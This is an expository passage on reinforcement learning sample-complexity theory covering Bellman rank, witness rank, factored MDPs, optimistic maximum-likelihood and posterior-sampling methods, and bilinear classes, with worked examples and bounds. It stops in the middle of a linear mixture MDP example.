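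Jiang and colleagues compare OLIVE with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' earlier algorithm for reactive problems with $S$ hidden states, which needed deterministic transitions. OLIVE does not need them, and its bound is smaller unless $S$ is larger than about $AH^3/\epsilon$. The bound grows more slowly with $H$, $A$ and $1/\epsilon$ but faster with $S$, as $S^2$. For contextual bandits, where $d=H=1$, it reduces to $A\log|F|/\epsilon^2$, which is optimal. For small MDPs, it is polynomially worse than the bounds of the best tabular algorithms.

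The paper includes a lower bound of order $dAH/\epsilon^2$ for MDPs with $d$ states per step. The construction combines about $dH$ separate bandit problems in one MDP. Each episode reaches at most one of them, and each takes about $A/\epsilon^2$ tries to solve. OLIVE's bound is larger by a factor of $dH^2\log|F|$. However, the lower bound comes from tabular problems, which may be easier than other problems of the same rank, so it was unclear when the paper appeared how much OLIVE's bound could be improved in general.

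### Validity, a weaker assumption than realizability

OLIVE does not need $Q^*$ to be in the hypothesis class $F$. Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if its average Bellman error is zero at every step under the greedy policy of every hypothesis in $F$. In an MDP, $Q^*$ is always valid, but other hypotheses can be too. OLIVE is guaranteed to output a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of that of the best greedy policy among the valid hypotheses in $F$. If $Q^*$ is in $F$, this best greedy policy is optimal.

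Validity is weaker than the Bellman optimality equation because OLIVE's V-type test uses only the greedy policy of $f$ and the values that $f$ assigns to that policy's actions. Changing the values of other actions makes no difference as long as the greedy actions stay the same. A hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a policy paired with a function that predicts the value of each state. The pair is valid if the predictions are the true values of following that policy, whether or not the policy is optimal. Every policy thus forms a valid pair with its value function, although only one function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation in every state. If a class lacks $Q^*$ but contains a policy that is 0.05 below the optimum, together with its exact value function, then OLIVE finds a policy at most $0.05+\epsilon$ below the optimum.

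The learner can also represent policies and value functions separately, with a class $\Pi$ for policies and a class $G$ for value functions, which replaces $\log|F|$ with $\log|\Pi|+\log|G|$. For infinite classes, the Natarajan dimension of $\Pi$ and the pseudo-dimension of $G$ replace the logarithms. The factor $A$ becomes $A^2$ in this version of the bound, though Jiang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis would remove the extra factor.

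A class with low Bellman rank may contain no valid hypothesis, in which case the guarantee does not apply. Suppose some images could come from either of the robot's rooms. A reactive function must give each such image a single value. If the rooms have different values, errors that cancel under one roll-in policy can reappear under another, so the class may have no valid hypothesis even though the Bellman rank is still at most 2.

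### Unknown rank and misspecification

OLIVE takes $d$ as an input because the threshold and the batch sizes depend on it. If $d$ is unknown, the learner can run OLIVE with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, ending a run if the number of rounds exceeds the cap for that guess. When a guess is too low, the batch size still matches the threshold, so valid hypotheses survive, and if the run stops by itself, its output is still nearly optimal. The cap is needed because such a run may make too little progress to stop by itself. The $i$-th run is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/(i(i+1))$, so the total is at most $\delta$. The final guess is at most $2d$, so the sample complexity rises only by constant and logarithmic factors.

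Exact validity and exact low rank are both unrealistic, so Jiang and colleagues also analyse a robust variant called OLIVER. It allows the best hypotheses to have average Bellman errors of up to $\theta$, and the factorisation to be off by up to $\eta$ in each entry. The learner raises its elimination threshold by $\theta$ to avoid discarding good hypotheses. With the same number of episodes as before, the output is within

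$$\epsilon+8H\sqrt d\,(\theta+\eta)$$

of the best policy of any hypothesis whose errors are at most $\theta$. The second term does not shrink with more data.

Jiang and colleagues call this a graceful degradation. The loss is only proportional to the size of the misspecification, but the multiplier is large. For $H=10$ and $d=5$ it is about 179, so a misspecification of 0.001 can lower the value by 0.18. Once $\theta+\eta$ exceeds about 0.0056, the bound is larger than 1, the highest possible total reward, and guarantees nothing. Du and colleagues, by contrast, write that performance bounds in reinforcement learning do not degrade gracefully with approximation error. They see this as a reason to allow infinite-dimensional hypothesis classes, whose flexibility may help to avoid the error.

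## Witness rank and learning with a class of models

OLIVE tests hypotheses that predict only values. A learner can instead start from a class $M$ of models, each of which gives a distribution over the reward and next state for every state and action. Planning in a model $m$ yields the Q-function $Q_m$ that would be optimal if $m$ were correct, along with its greedy policy $\pi_m$ and predicted value $V_m$. This approach is model-based, while methods that learn only values or policies are model-free.

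Realizability now means that the true model $m^*$ belongs to $M$. This assumption is stronger than the earlier one, because it implies that $Q^*$ is among the Q-functions derived from $M$, but a model can have the right Q-function and the wrong transitions. For the robot of the previous section, a value function predicts the reward that follows each camera image, while a model also has to give the probability of every image behind every door. But each transition tests a model more thoroughly, because the learner can compare the whole next state with the prediction. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) analyzed the benefit of this extra information in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*. They defined the witness rank, a model-based counterpart of the Bellman rank, and gave an algorithm whose sample complexity depends on it.

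### Measuring the misfit of a model

Write $V_{m,h+1}(s')$ for the value that model $m$ assigns to state $s'$ at step $h+1$. Since $Q_m$ satisfies the Bellman equation inside $m$, the average Bellman error of $Q_m$ under a roll-in policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathcal{E}_h(m,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(r,s')\sim m}\big[r+V_{m,h+1}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(r,s')\sim m^*}\big[r+V_{m,h+1}(s')\big]\Big],$$

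where $\pi$ chooses the first $h-1$ actions and $\pi_m$ chooses $a_h$. The Bellman error therefore compares the model with the environment through a single function, $r+V_{m,h+1}(s')$. A model can be badly wrong about the next state and still get the average of this one function right.

An integral probability metric compares two distributions $P$ and $P'$ through a whole class $\Psi$ of test functions:

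$$\sup_{\psi\in\Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\psi]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\psi].$$

The class $\Psi$ must be symmetric, meaning that it contains $-\psi$ whenever it contains $\psi$. If $\Psi$ contains every function with values between $-1$ and $1$, the metric is the total variation distance, $\sum_z|P(z)-P'(z)|$ (many textbooks use half of this). Suppose that in a model of the robot's environment, door 2 leads to $u$ with probability 0.7 and to $v$ with probability 0.3, while the true probabilities are both 0.5. The test function that is 1 on images from $u$ and $-1$ on images from $v$ averages 0.4 under the model and 0 in reality, so the total variation distance is at least 0.4. If the model assigned the same value to both rooms, this mistake would not affect its Bellman error.

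The witnessed model misfit applies such a metric at step $h$:

$$\mathcal{W}_h(m,\pi)=\sup_{\psi\in\Psi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(r,s')\sim m}\big[\psi(s_h,a_h,r,s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(r,s')\sim m^*}\big[\psi(s_h,a_h,r,s')\big]\Big],$$

with the same policies choosing the actions. The true model has zero misfit under every roll-in policy. A wrong model can also have zero misfit under some policies, if it is accurate in the states they reach, and it takes a policy that reaches other states to expose ("witness") the error. With total variation, the best test function can differ from one state and action to the next, so the misfit is the average distance over the states visited. Errors in different states then cannot cancel, as the Bellman errors of $f^3$ did behind door 2.

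Sun and colleagues assume Bellman domination, which requires $\mathcal{W}_h(m,\pi_{m'})\ge\mathcal{E}_h(m,\pi_{m'})$ for every pair of models. One way to guarantee it is to put the functions $r+V_{m,h+1}(s')$ and their negatives into $\Psi$ for every $m$ in $M$. Total variation satisfies it automatically if the test functions may take values up to 2. The assumption ties the misfit to reward, because the earlier identity for Bellman errors now gives

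$$V_m-V^{\pi_m}=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathcal{E}_h(m,\pi_m)\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathcal{W}_h(m,\pi_m).$$

If a policy earns less than its model predicts, the misfit at some step must be at least $1/H$ of the shortfall.

### Witness rank

Realizability and Bellman domination are not enough for efficient learning. Sun and colleagues show this with a version of the tree with one good path, in which each model names a different winning path, and every algorithm needs on the order of $A^{H-1}/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The rank condition that rules out such cases involves two matrices per step, each with a row for every roll-in policy $\pi_{m'}$ and a column for every tested model $m$. One contains the Bellman errors and the other the misfits. For a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the witness rank is the smallest $d$ such that at every step some matrix $B_h$ of rank at most $d$ lies between them:

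$$\kappa\,\mathcal{E}_h(m,\pi_{m'})\ \le\ B_h(m',m)\ \le\ \mathcal{W}_h(m,\pi_{m'})\quad\text{for all } m,m'\in M.$$

As with Bellman rank, the vectors that factorise $B_h$ must have bounded length, and the bound $\zeta$ enters the guarantee only through its logarithm.

By Bellman domination, the Bellman error matrix satisfies both inequalities with $\kappa=1$, so it is a valid choice of $B_h$. The witness rank is therefore at most the rank of this matrix, which is the V-type Bellman rank of the class of Q-functions derived from $M$. It follows that tabular MDPs, low-rank MDPs, reactive POMDPs and reactive PSRs have low witness rank. A smaller $\kappa$ allows more matrices and can lower the rank, but the sample bound grows as $1/\kappa^2$.

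When the value functions come from the models, the inequality above always holds under Sun and colleagues' definition, so the two ranks are comparable, although Steier calls them incomparable in general. The sample bounds are incomparable in general because they also depend on the sizes of the classes.

If $B_h$ is the misfit matrix and has rank $d$, some $d$ of its rows span all the others, so a model with a nonzero misfit under any policy also has one under at least one of those $d$ policies. Rolling in with these $d$ policies would therefore be enough to detect every wrong model.

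### The algorithm and its sample bound

Like OLIVE, the algorithm runs in rounds, but it uses models in place of value functions. The learner follows the policy $\pi_t$ of the most optimistic surviving model $m_t$ and stops if the average reward is within $\epsilon/2$ of the predicted value. Otherwise it picks a step $h_t$ at which the estimated Bellman error of $m_t$ is at least $\epsilon/(4H)$ and collects a larger batch there, as OLIVE does. The learner then applies a new elimination test, discarding every model whose estimated misfit $\mathcal{W}_{h_t}(m,\pi_t)$ exceeds $\phi=\kappa\epsilon/(48H\sqrt d)$.

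For each test function, the learner averages the difference between the function's expected value under the model and its value on the observed transition, weighting the episodes as in OLIVE. The largest of these averages is its estimate of the misfit.

The learner does not need to know $B_h$, which appears only in the proof. Suppose the estimates are accurate. The model that triggered the round has a Bellman error of at least $\epsilon/(8H)$, so the left inequality gives it an entry in $B_h$ of at least $\kappa\epsilon/(8H)=6\sqrt d\,\phi$. The models that survive the round have a misfit of at most $2\phi$, so the right inequality limits their entries to $2\phi$. The gap between these two numbers is the one that the ellipsoid argument for OLIVE needs, and the number of rounds is again about $dH$, up to a logarithmic factor. With a large batch in each round, the total number of episodes is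 of order

$$\frac{H^3d^2A\,\log(|M||\Psi|/\delta)}{(\kappa\epsilon)^2},$$

leaving out other logarithmic factors. If the learner does not know $d$ and $\kappa$, it can try successively larger guesses, as in OLIVE, and the bound stays the same up to logarithms.

The factor $\log|\Psi|$ is a problem for total variation, whose infinite set of test functions can fit any finite sample. Sun and colleagues solve this with the Scheffé tournament, an idea from density estimation. Before collecting data, the learner computes, for each pair of models, the test function that best tells them apart on states simulated with one model of the pair under a third model's policy. This gives at most $2H|M|^3$ functions, so $\log|\Psi|$ is only about $3\log|M|$. Because the true model is in $M$, these functions include the best one for every misfit the learner has to measure.

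The bound has nearly the same form as OLIVE's:

| Factor | OLIVE | Model-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | $H^3$ | $H^3$ |
| Actions | $A$ | $A$ |
| Structure | Bellman rank squared | witness rank squared |
| Accuracy | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/(\kappa\epsilon)^2$ |
| Size of the classes | $\log\lvert F\rvert$ | $\log\lvert M\rvert+\log\lvert\Psi\rvert$ |

If the witness rank is 5 where the Bellman rank is 50, and $\kappa=1$, the structural factor falls by a factor of 100. The last row can cancel this gain. Suppose each image contains 10,000 background pixels that have no effect on reward, and each pixel changes from step to step according to one of two possible rules. The value functions need not depend on these pixels, but the class of models needs $2^{10{,}000}$ versions of each model, which adds about 6,900 to $\log|M|$. If $\log|F|$ is 14, the last factor is then about 500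 times as large for the model-based learner. Neither bound is better in general, but the model-based one is better when the environment is not much harder to describe than its optimal Q-function.

### Factored MDPs

The main example with low witness rank and high Bellman rank is the factored MDP. Its state is a list of $n$ variables, each with $k$ possible values, and each variable $i$ has a set of parents $\mathrm{pa}_i$, the variables that directly influence it. Given the state and action, the variables change independently of one another:

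$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_h^{(i)}\big(s'[i]\ \big|\ s[\mathrm{pa}_i],a\big).$$

In a factory with 20 machines, each either working or broken, the chance that a machine breaks might depend only on its own condition and that of one neighbour. Analyses usually assume that the learner knows the reward function and each machine's parents, meaning the machines whose conditions affect it, but not the probabilities. The number of unknown parameters is $N=\sum_i HA\,k^{1+|\mathrm{pa}_i|}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $A$ is the number of actions, $k$ is the number of conditions a machine can be in, and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ is the set of parents of machine $i$. With 4 actions and 10 steps, $N$ is 6,400, while an unrestricted table of transitions between the $2^{20}$ states would have more than $4\times10^{13}$ entries.

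To exploit this structure, Sun and colleagues use test functions that are sums of $n$ parts, where part $i$ looks only at the new value of variable $i$, the old values of its parents, and the action. They also let the tested action be uniformly random, since the optimal policy of a factored model may depend on all variables at once. The misfit is then

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{a}\sum_{u}\ \frac{\Pr\big(s_h[\mathrm{pa}_i]=u\mid\pi\big)}{A}\ \cdot\ \big\|P_m^{(i)}(\cdot\mid u,a)-P_{m^*}^{(i)}(\cdot\mid u,a)\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

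where $u$ runs over the possible values of the parents. The first factor depends only on the roll-in policy and the second only on the model. The sum is an inner product with one coordinate for each combination of variable, action and parents' values, so the rank is at most $A\sum_i k^{|\mathrm{pa}_i|}$, which is 320 for the factory. Bellman domination holds up to a factor of $A$, so $\kappa=1/A$. No such bound holds for the Bellman rank, because the value of a state can depend on all its variables together and the Bellman error then depends on their joint distribution.

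The resulting algorithm needs on the order of $n^2N^3HA^2\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial in the number of parameters, but the powers are high. For the factory with $\epsilon=0.1$, it is more than $10^{18}$ episodes, while the tabular bound of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ is about $4\times10^{11}$. With 100 machines, the factored bound rises to about $5\times10^{21}$ and the tabular bound to about $5\times10^{35}$.

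### An exponential separation

Sun and colleagues use a small factored MDP to show that a model-based learner can need exponentially fewer episodes than any model-free learner. The state has $n$ coordinates, all 0 at the start, and an episode has $H=n+2$ steps. At each of the first $n$ steps, the learner chooses $-1$ or $+1$, which becomes the value of the next coordinate. At step $n+1$, only one action is available, and each coordinate that differs from the corresponding entry of a hidden sequence $p^*$ changes to 2. The reward at the last step is 1 if the state contains no 2, and 0 otherwise. The class $M$ has $2^n$ models, one for each possible hidden sequence.

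A learner that sees the state needs only one episode to find the hidden sequence. Suppose $n=4$, the hidden sequence is $(-1,+1,+1,-1)$, and the learner tries $(+1,+1,-1,-1)$. It ends in the state $(2,+1,2,-1)$, where each 2 marks a wrong choice. Reversing the first and third choices gives the hidden sequence.

The two matrices at step $n+1$ show the same contrast. For $n=2$ and hidden sequence $(-1,-1)$, with the four sequences in the order $(-1,-1)$, $(-1,+1)$, $(+1,-1)$, $(+1,+1)$, they are

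$$\mathcal{E}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-1&-1\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\mathcal{W}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&2&4\\0&2&2&4\\0&2&2&4\\0&2&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A wrong value function has a nonzero Bellman error only if the roll-in policy plays the hidden sequence or the sequence to which the function assigns the highest value. The misfit of a wrong model is twice the number of coordinates in which its sequence differs from the hidden one, under every roll-in policy. In general, the Bellman error matrix has rank $2^n-1$ and the misfit matrix has rank 1.

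High Bellman rank explains why OLIVE's guarantee fails here, but the lower bound applies to every algorithm that is model-free in a specific sense. Such an algorithm receives a class $G$ of functions of states and actions and, instead of the state $s$, sees only the values $g(s,a)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every action $a$. In the construction, $G$ contains the optimal Q-functions and policies of the $2^n$ models, so it contains $Q^*$.

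During the first $n+1$ steps, the Q-function for a sequence $p$ is 1 if the choices so far, together with the next action, agree with $p$, and 0 otherwise. The learner can infer only its own past choices from these values. At the last step all the Q-functions equal the reward, so the learner sees a list of ones if it found the hidden sequence and a list of zeros if it did not. It can no longer see the positions of the 2s, which revealed the hidden sequence.

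To turn this into a proof, Sun and colleagues build a second family of environments in which every wrong sequence leads to the same final state, with a 2 in every coordinate. In that family, even a learner that sees the state faces a bandit problem with $2^n$ arms, only one of which gives a reward. The lists of values are identical in the two families, so a model-free algorithm behaves the same way in both and needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes in the first family too. With substantially fewer episodes, its output for some hidden sequence is at least $\tfrac12$ below the optimum with probability at least one third. For $n=30$, there are about a billion sequences to try, while a learner that sees the state needs only one episode in the first family.

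### How much depends on the definition of "model-free"

An older definition classified algorithms by the memory they use, which makes sense only when the learner stores a table. Sun and colleagues instead classify them by the information they use. Their definition covers OLIVE, Q-learning and direct policy search. It also covers methods that adjust the parameters of a Q-function by gradient steps, because the learner can approximate the gradient at a state by comparing the values of functions with slightly different parameters. In the tabular case the definition imposes no restriction, because the list of values identifies the state. For each state, the class of all Q-functions includes a function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

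Some algorithms usually called model-free fall outside the definition, such as those that estimate how often a policy visits each state and action. Sun and colleagues point out that the known algorithms of this kind did not address exploration. A more serious limitation is that the lower bound depends on the choice of $G$. Sun and colleagues show that it does not hold for a slightly richer class. This class keeps the same transitions and adds, for each coordinate $i$ and each value $j$ among $-1$, $1$ and $2$, models whose final reward is 1 when coordinate $i$ differs from $j$. For each coordinate, exactly one of the three new rewards is 0 in the final state, and it identifies the coordinate's value. A model-free learner can therefore determine the whole state and needs only a constant number of episodes.

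The enlarged class has $(3n+1)2^n$ models. For $n=30$ this raises the logarithm of its size only from about 21 to about 25, and the learner no longer needs exponentially many samples. Bellman completeness makes no difference here, since the original class of Q-functions is already complete. The learner lacked functions that depend on the parts of the state that matter.

Sun and colleagues defend their choice of $G$ as the smallest class guaranteed to contain the optimal Q-function and policy, so the comparison is between learners given the same hypotheses. That standard is reasonable for algorithms that assume only realizability, and the theorem rules out a general polynomial guarantee for any of them. The theorem is weaker evidence about model-free methods in practice, because a neural network that takes the raw state as input represents many functions besides the optimal ones, and some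 of these may provide information that the small class does not. The separation comes from what the learner can observe through its function class, and storing a model is one way to ensure that it observes enough.

### Maximum likelihood instead of test functions

Later algorithms drop the test functions and judge a model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that keeps every model whose log-likelihood on all past data is within $\beta$ of the highest in the class. The algorithm picks the model in this set with the highest predicted value, collects new trajectories with that model's policy, and updates the set. With $\beta$ of order $\log(|M|T/\delta)$, the true model stays in the set with high probability.

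The analysis uses the standard fact about likelihood that, with high probability, every surviving model is close to the true one on the policies the learner has already followed, meaning that the squared total variation distances add up to at most a constant times $\beta$. Low witness rank then limits how often a model that fits all the past policies can fail on the next one, and the errors over $T$ episodes add up to about $\sqrt{d\beta T}$. Liu and colleagues use a slightly stricter version of the witness rank condition, in which the total variation misfit must itself be within a factor of $\kappa$ of a $d$-dimensional inner product. They report that all the examples in Sun and colleagues' paper satisfy it.

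In the Q-type version, where the roll-in policy also chooses the tested action, the algorithm has regret of order

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{d\,T\log|M|}$$

times a polynomial in $H$. To Liu and colleagues' knowledge this was the first such regret bound for witness rank. It applies to factored MDPs, with $d=A\sum_i k^{|\mathrm{pa}_i|}$ and $\kappa=1/n$. The random action that Sun and colleagues needed there is unnecessary, because the joint probability of the parents' values and the action depends only on the roll-in policy.

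In the V-type version, the learner has to try random actions at each step, and the episodes in which it does so can lose a lot of reward. The theorem does not count these losses, so it gives a PAC guarantee but no regret bound. The number of episodes is of order $A^2d\log|M|/(\kappa\epsilon)^2$, again times a polynomial in $H$. This bound is linear in $d$, while Sun and colleagues' is quadratic, but it contains $A^2$ instead of $A$. Ignoring $H$, it is better only if the witness rank exceeds the number of actions.

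The same method also applies beyond witness rank. Liu and colleagues point out that a single inner product cannot describe the model error even in some basic POMDPs, and replace it with a sum of absolute values of many inner products. They also give a version that learns without rewards. In each round it follows the policy on which two remaining models differ most, and at the end any remaining model is accurate enough to plan for every reward function. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts optimistic maximum likelihood to quantum hidden Markov models, in which the hidden state is a quantum system.

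### Posterior sampling over models

A learner can also choose models at random. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) studied an algorithm for tabular MDPs that starts from a prior distribution over models. Before each episode, the algorithm updates the distribution with the data so far, draws one model from it and follows that model's optimal policy. It explores without explicit optimism because it can still draw models that the data have not ruled out. Its expected regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AHT}$ for $T$ episodes, but the expectation assumes that the true model is drawn from the prior.

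*Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) restores some optimism to obtain a guarantee that holds whichever model in the class is the true one. Its algorithm gives each model a weight that rises with the likelihood it assigns to past transitions, falls with its squared error in predicting rewards, and rises with its predicted value. The algorithm then draws a model according to these weights. In the V-type version with finitely many actions, it follows the model's policy up to a randomly chosen step, takes a uniformly random action there, and updates the weights with the resulting transition.

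The proof has to deal with a mismatch between the error that matters and the error the data measure. The loss in an episode depends on how wrong the drawn model is in the states that its own policy reaches. The weights control how wrong a typical model is in the states that an independently drawn model's policy reaches. Agarwal and Zhang call the ratio between the two errors a decoupling coefficient, and they show that low witness rank limits it to about $4Ad/\kappa^2$. The resulting number of episodes is of order

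$$\frac{H^2dA\,\log|M|}{(\kappa\epsilon)^2}.$$

This bound is smaller than Sun and colleagues' by a factor of about $dH$, and it has no term for test functions. It also avoids the $A^2$ in Liu and colleagues' V-type bound but, like that bound, it covers only the policies of the chosen models and leaves out the losses from random actions.

Choosing actions uniformly at random does not work when there are infinitely many. If the model errors are also linear in some unknown features of the action, the learner can draw two models independently, follow the first model's policy to the tested step, and take the action given by the second model's policy there. The sample bound then grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. In Q-type problems, the learner follows the policy of one drawn model, and the average loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ with no dependence on the number of actions. These problems include a class of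 nonlinear control systems in which the next state is a linear function of known features of the state and action, plus Gaussian noise.

In *GEC*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) extend optimistic posterior sampling to both value functions and models. Their generalized eluder coefficient compares a hypothesis's error on the next policy with its errors on past data, and it is small whenever the witness rank is small. For a finite class of models $M$, they obtain regret of order $\sqrt{c\,HT\log|M|}$, where $c$ is this coefficient.

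All these guarantees worsen polynomially as episodes become longer, even though the total reward never exceeds 1. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the transition probabilities are the same at every step, maximum likelihood with optimistic planning has regret with no polynomial dependence on $H$. The regret also scales with the variance of the policies' total rewards, so it is smaller when the environment is nearly deterministic. Researchers study horizon-free bounds to find out whether planning over many steps makes reinforcement learning harder than bandit problems (*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making*, 2025).

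## Bilinear classes and the BiLin-UCB algorithm

The proofs for OLIVE and for Sun and colleagues' model-based algorithm both require an error that bounds how much reward the chosen policy loses, and both require data from one policy to be useful for testing every remaining hypothesis. Du and colleagues defined bilinear classes by these two requirements and left the rest unspecified, including the choice of test.

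### The definition

A hypothesis $f$ in the class $F$ can now be a value function or a model, as long as it determines a Q-function $Q_{f,h}$ and a V-function $V_{f,h}(s)=\max_a Q_{f,h}(s,a)$ at every step. The definition requires realizability, so some $f^*$ in $F$ has $Q^*$ as its Q-function. At step $h$, the learner observes the transition $o_h=(s_h,a_h,r_h,s_{h+1})$.

The learner also has a discrepancy function $\ell_g(o_h,f)$ and an estimation policy $\pi_{\text{est}}(g)$. The discrepancy function returns a number computed from a single transition, which the learner uses to test $f$ on data gathered under another hypothesis $g$. The estimation policy chooses the action at the tested step, and is usually either $\pi_g$ (on-policy estimation) or uniformly random.

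These ingredients form a bilinear class if, at every step $h$, there are maps $W_h$ and $X_h$ from $F$ into a vector space with an inner product that satisfy two conditions for all $f$ and $g$ in $F$. The bounding condition is

$$\big|\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_f)\big|\le\big|\langle W_h(f)-W_h(f^*),\,X_h(f)\rangle\big|,$$

and the estimation condition is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_g\big[\ell_g(o_h,f)\big]\big|=\big|\langle W_h(f)-W_h(f^*),\,X_h(g)\rangle\big|.$$

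In the expectation $\mathbb{E}_g$, the policy $\pi_g$ chooses the actions at steps $1$ to $h-1$ and $\pi_{\text{est}}(g)$ chooses $a_h$.

The inner products on the right form a table with a row for each $g$ and a column for each $f$. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions, the table has rank at most $d$. The bounding condition applies only to the diagonal, where each hypothesis is tested on data from its own policy, and requires the entries there to be at least as large as the Bellman errors. The Bellman errors off the diagonal can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the discrepancy function estimates the table's entries. Subtracting $W_h(f^*)$ makes the column of $f^*$ zero, so the true hypothesis has zero average discrepancy whichever hypothesis gathered the data.

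Both versions of Bellman rank fit the definition. For the Q-type, estimation is on-policy and the discrepancy is the Bellman error on the observed transition,

$$\ell_g(o_h,f)=Q_{f,h}(s_h,a_h)-r_h-V_{f,h+1}(s_{h+1}).$$

For the V-type, the action is uniformly random, and the discrepancy is this quantity multiplied by OLIVE's weight, which is $A$ if $a_h$ is the action $\pi_f$ would take and 0 otherwise.

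The learner never needs to know $W_h$ or $X_h$. It computes averages of $\ell$, and the definition guarantees that these are inner products of some pair of vectors. Only the proof uses the vectors themselves, to show that the learner cannot keep choosing hypotheses that fit past data but fail on new data. The learner does need bounds on the vectors' dimension and length, because these affect how many rounds it should run.

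### Three classes tested with the Bellman error

In the next three examples, estimation is on-policy and the discrepancy is the Bellman error. The average discrepancy therefore equals $\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_f)$ when $f=g$, so the bounding condition follows from the estimation condition. We then only have to split the average Bellman error of $f$ on data from $\pi_g$ into one factor that depends on $f$ and one that depends on $g$.

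**Linear Bellman complete classes.** Suppose a known feature map $\phi$ turns each state and action into a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and each hypothesis is a list of weight vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H$ with $Q_{f,h}(s,a)=\theta_h^\top\phi(s,a)$. The class is linear Bellman complete if it is realizable and the Bellman operator turns each of these functions into another linear one. In other words, for every $\theta_{h+1}$ there is a vector $\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1})$ with

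$$\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1})^\top\phi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_h+\max_{a'}\theta_{h+1}^\top\phi(s_{h+1},a')\,\big|\,s_h=s,\ a_h=a\big].$$

The average Bellman error is then the average of $(\theta_h-\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1}))^\top\phi(s_h,a_h)$, which gives

$$W_h(f)=\theta_h-\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1}),\qquad X_h(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The maximum over next actions is not linear in $\theta_{h+1}$, but completeness places it inside $\mathcal{T}_h$, where it depends only on $f$. The learner cannot compute $W_h(f)$ because $\mathcal{T}_h$ depends on the unknown transitions.

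The best-known special case is the linear MDP, in which expected rewards are linear in $\phi$ and the transition probabilities are $P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$ for unknown vectors $\mu_h(s')$. The expected value of any function of the next state is then linear in $\phi(s,a)$, so completeness holds automatically.

**Low occupancy complexity.** Here the structure lies in where the policies go. The probability that $\pi_g$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ has the form $b_h(g)^\top\phi_h(s,a)$, and the learner may know neither $b_h$ nor $\phi_h$. If $\delta_{f,h}(s,a)$ is the expected Bellman error of $f$ at a single state and action, the average under $\pi_g$ is

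$$\sum_{s,a}b_h(g)^\top\phi_h(s,a)\,\delta_{f,h}(s,a),$$

so that

$$W_h(f)=\sum_{s,a}\phi_h(s,a)\,\delta_{f,h}(s,a),\qquad X_h(g)=b_h(g).$$

The only condition this argument places on the hypotheses is realizability, so they may be neural networks. A tabular MDP is the simplest case, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. If only the distribution of states has this form, the learner can choose its action at the tested step uniformly at random, as in the V-type.

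**Linear $Q^*/V^*$.** Du and colleagues introduced this model along with low occupancy complexity. The optimal functions are each linear in a known feature map: $Q^*_h(s,a)=(w^*_h)^\top\phi(s,a)$ and $V^*_h(s)=(\theta^*_h)^\top\psi(s)$. A hypothesis is a list of pairs $(w_h,\theta_h)$, and $F$ contains only lists that satisfy $\max_a w_h^\top\phi(s,a)=\theta_h^\top\psi(s)$ in every state. Discarding the other lists requires no data, but it may be computationally hard.

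This class need not be Bellman complete. The derivation instead uses the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, by which the expected reward at $(s_h,a_h)$ is $Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)$ minus the expected value of $V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. Substituting this for the reward turns the average Bellman error into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\big[(w_h-w^*_h)^\top\phi(s_h,a_h)-(\theta_{h+1}-\theta^*_{h+1})^\top\psi(s_{h+1})\big],$$

and therefore

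$$W_h(f)=\begin{pmatrix}w_h\\-\theta_{h+1}\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_h(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\begin{pmatrix}\phi(s_h,a_h)\\\psi(s_{h+1})\end{pmatrix}.$$

Unlike in the previous two examples, $W_h(f^*)$ is not zero here, which is why the definition subtracts it. The features $\psi$ are essential because without them the value of the next state would be $\max_a w_{h+1}^\top\phi(s_{h+1},a)$, whose average under $\pi_g$ does not split into two factors. If only $Q^*$ is linear, some problems need exponentially many episodes.

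One application is state aggregation, where a known rule assigns states to $k$ groups and $Q^*$ depends only on the group and the action. If $\phi$ has one coordinate for each group-action pair and $\psi$ has one for each group, this is a linear $Q^*/V^*$ model of dimension $k(A+1)$.

### Linear mixture MDPs, and a discrepancy that is not the Bellman error

In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features with unknown weights:

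$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=(\theta^*_h)^\top\phi(s,a,s'),\qquad \mathbb{E}[r_h\mid s,a]=(\theta^*_h)^\top\psi(s,a).$$

The name comes from the case where the learner has $d$ base models, such as simulators with different settings, and the real environment is a weighted mixture of them. The features are then the base models' predictions. A hypothesis is a model with its own weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H$.

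For a small example, suppose a robot chooses one of two doors at step 1. If the door opens, the robot enters the room behind it; otherwise it stays in a corridor where there is no reward. It collects its reward at step 2. The two base models are:

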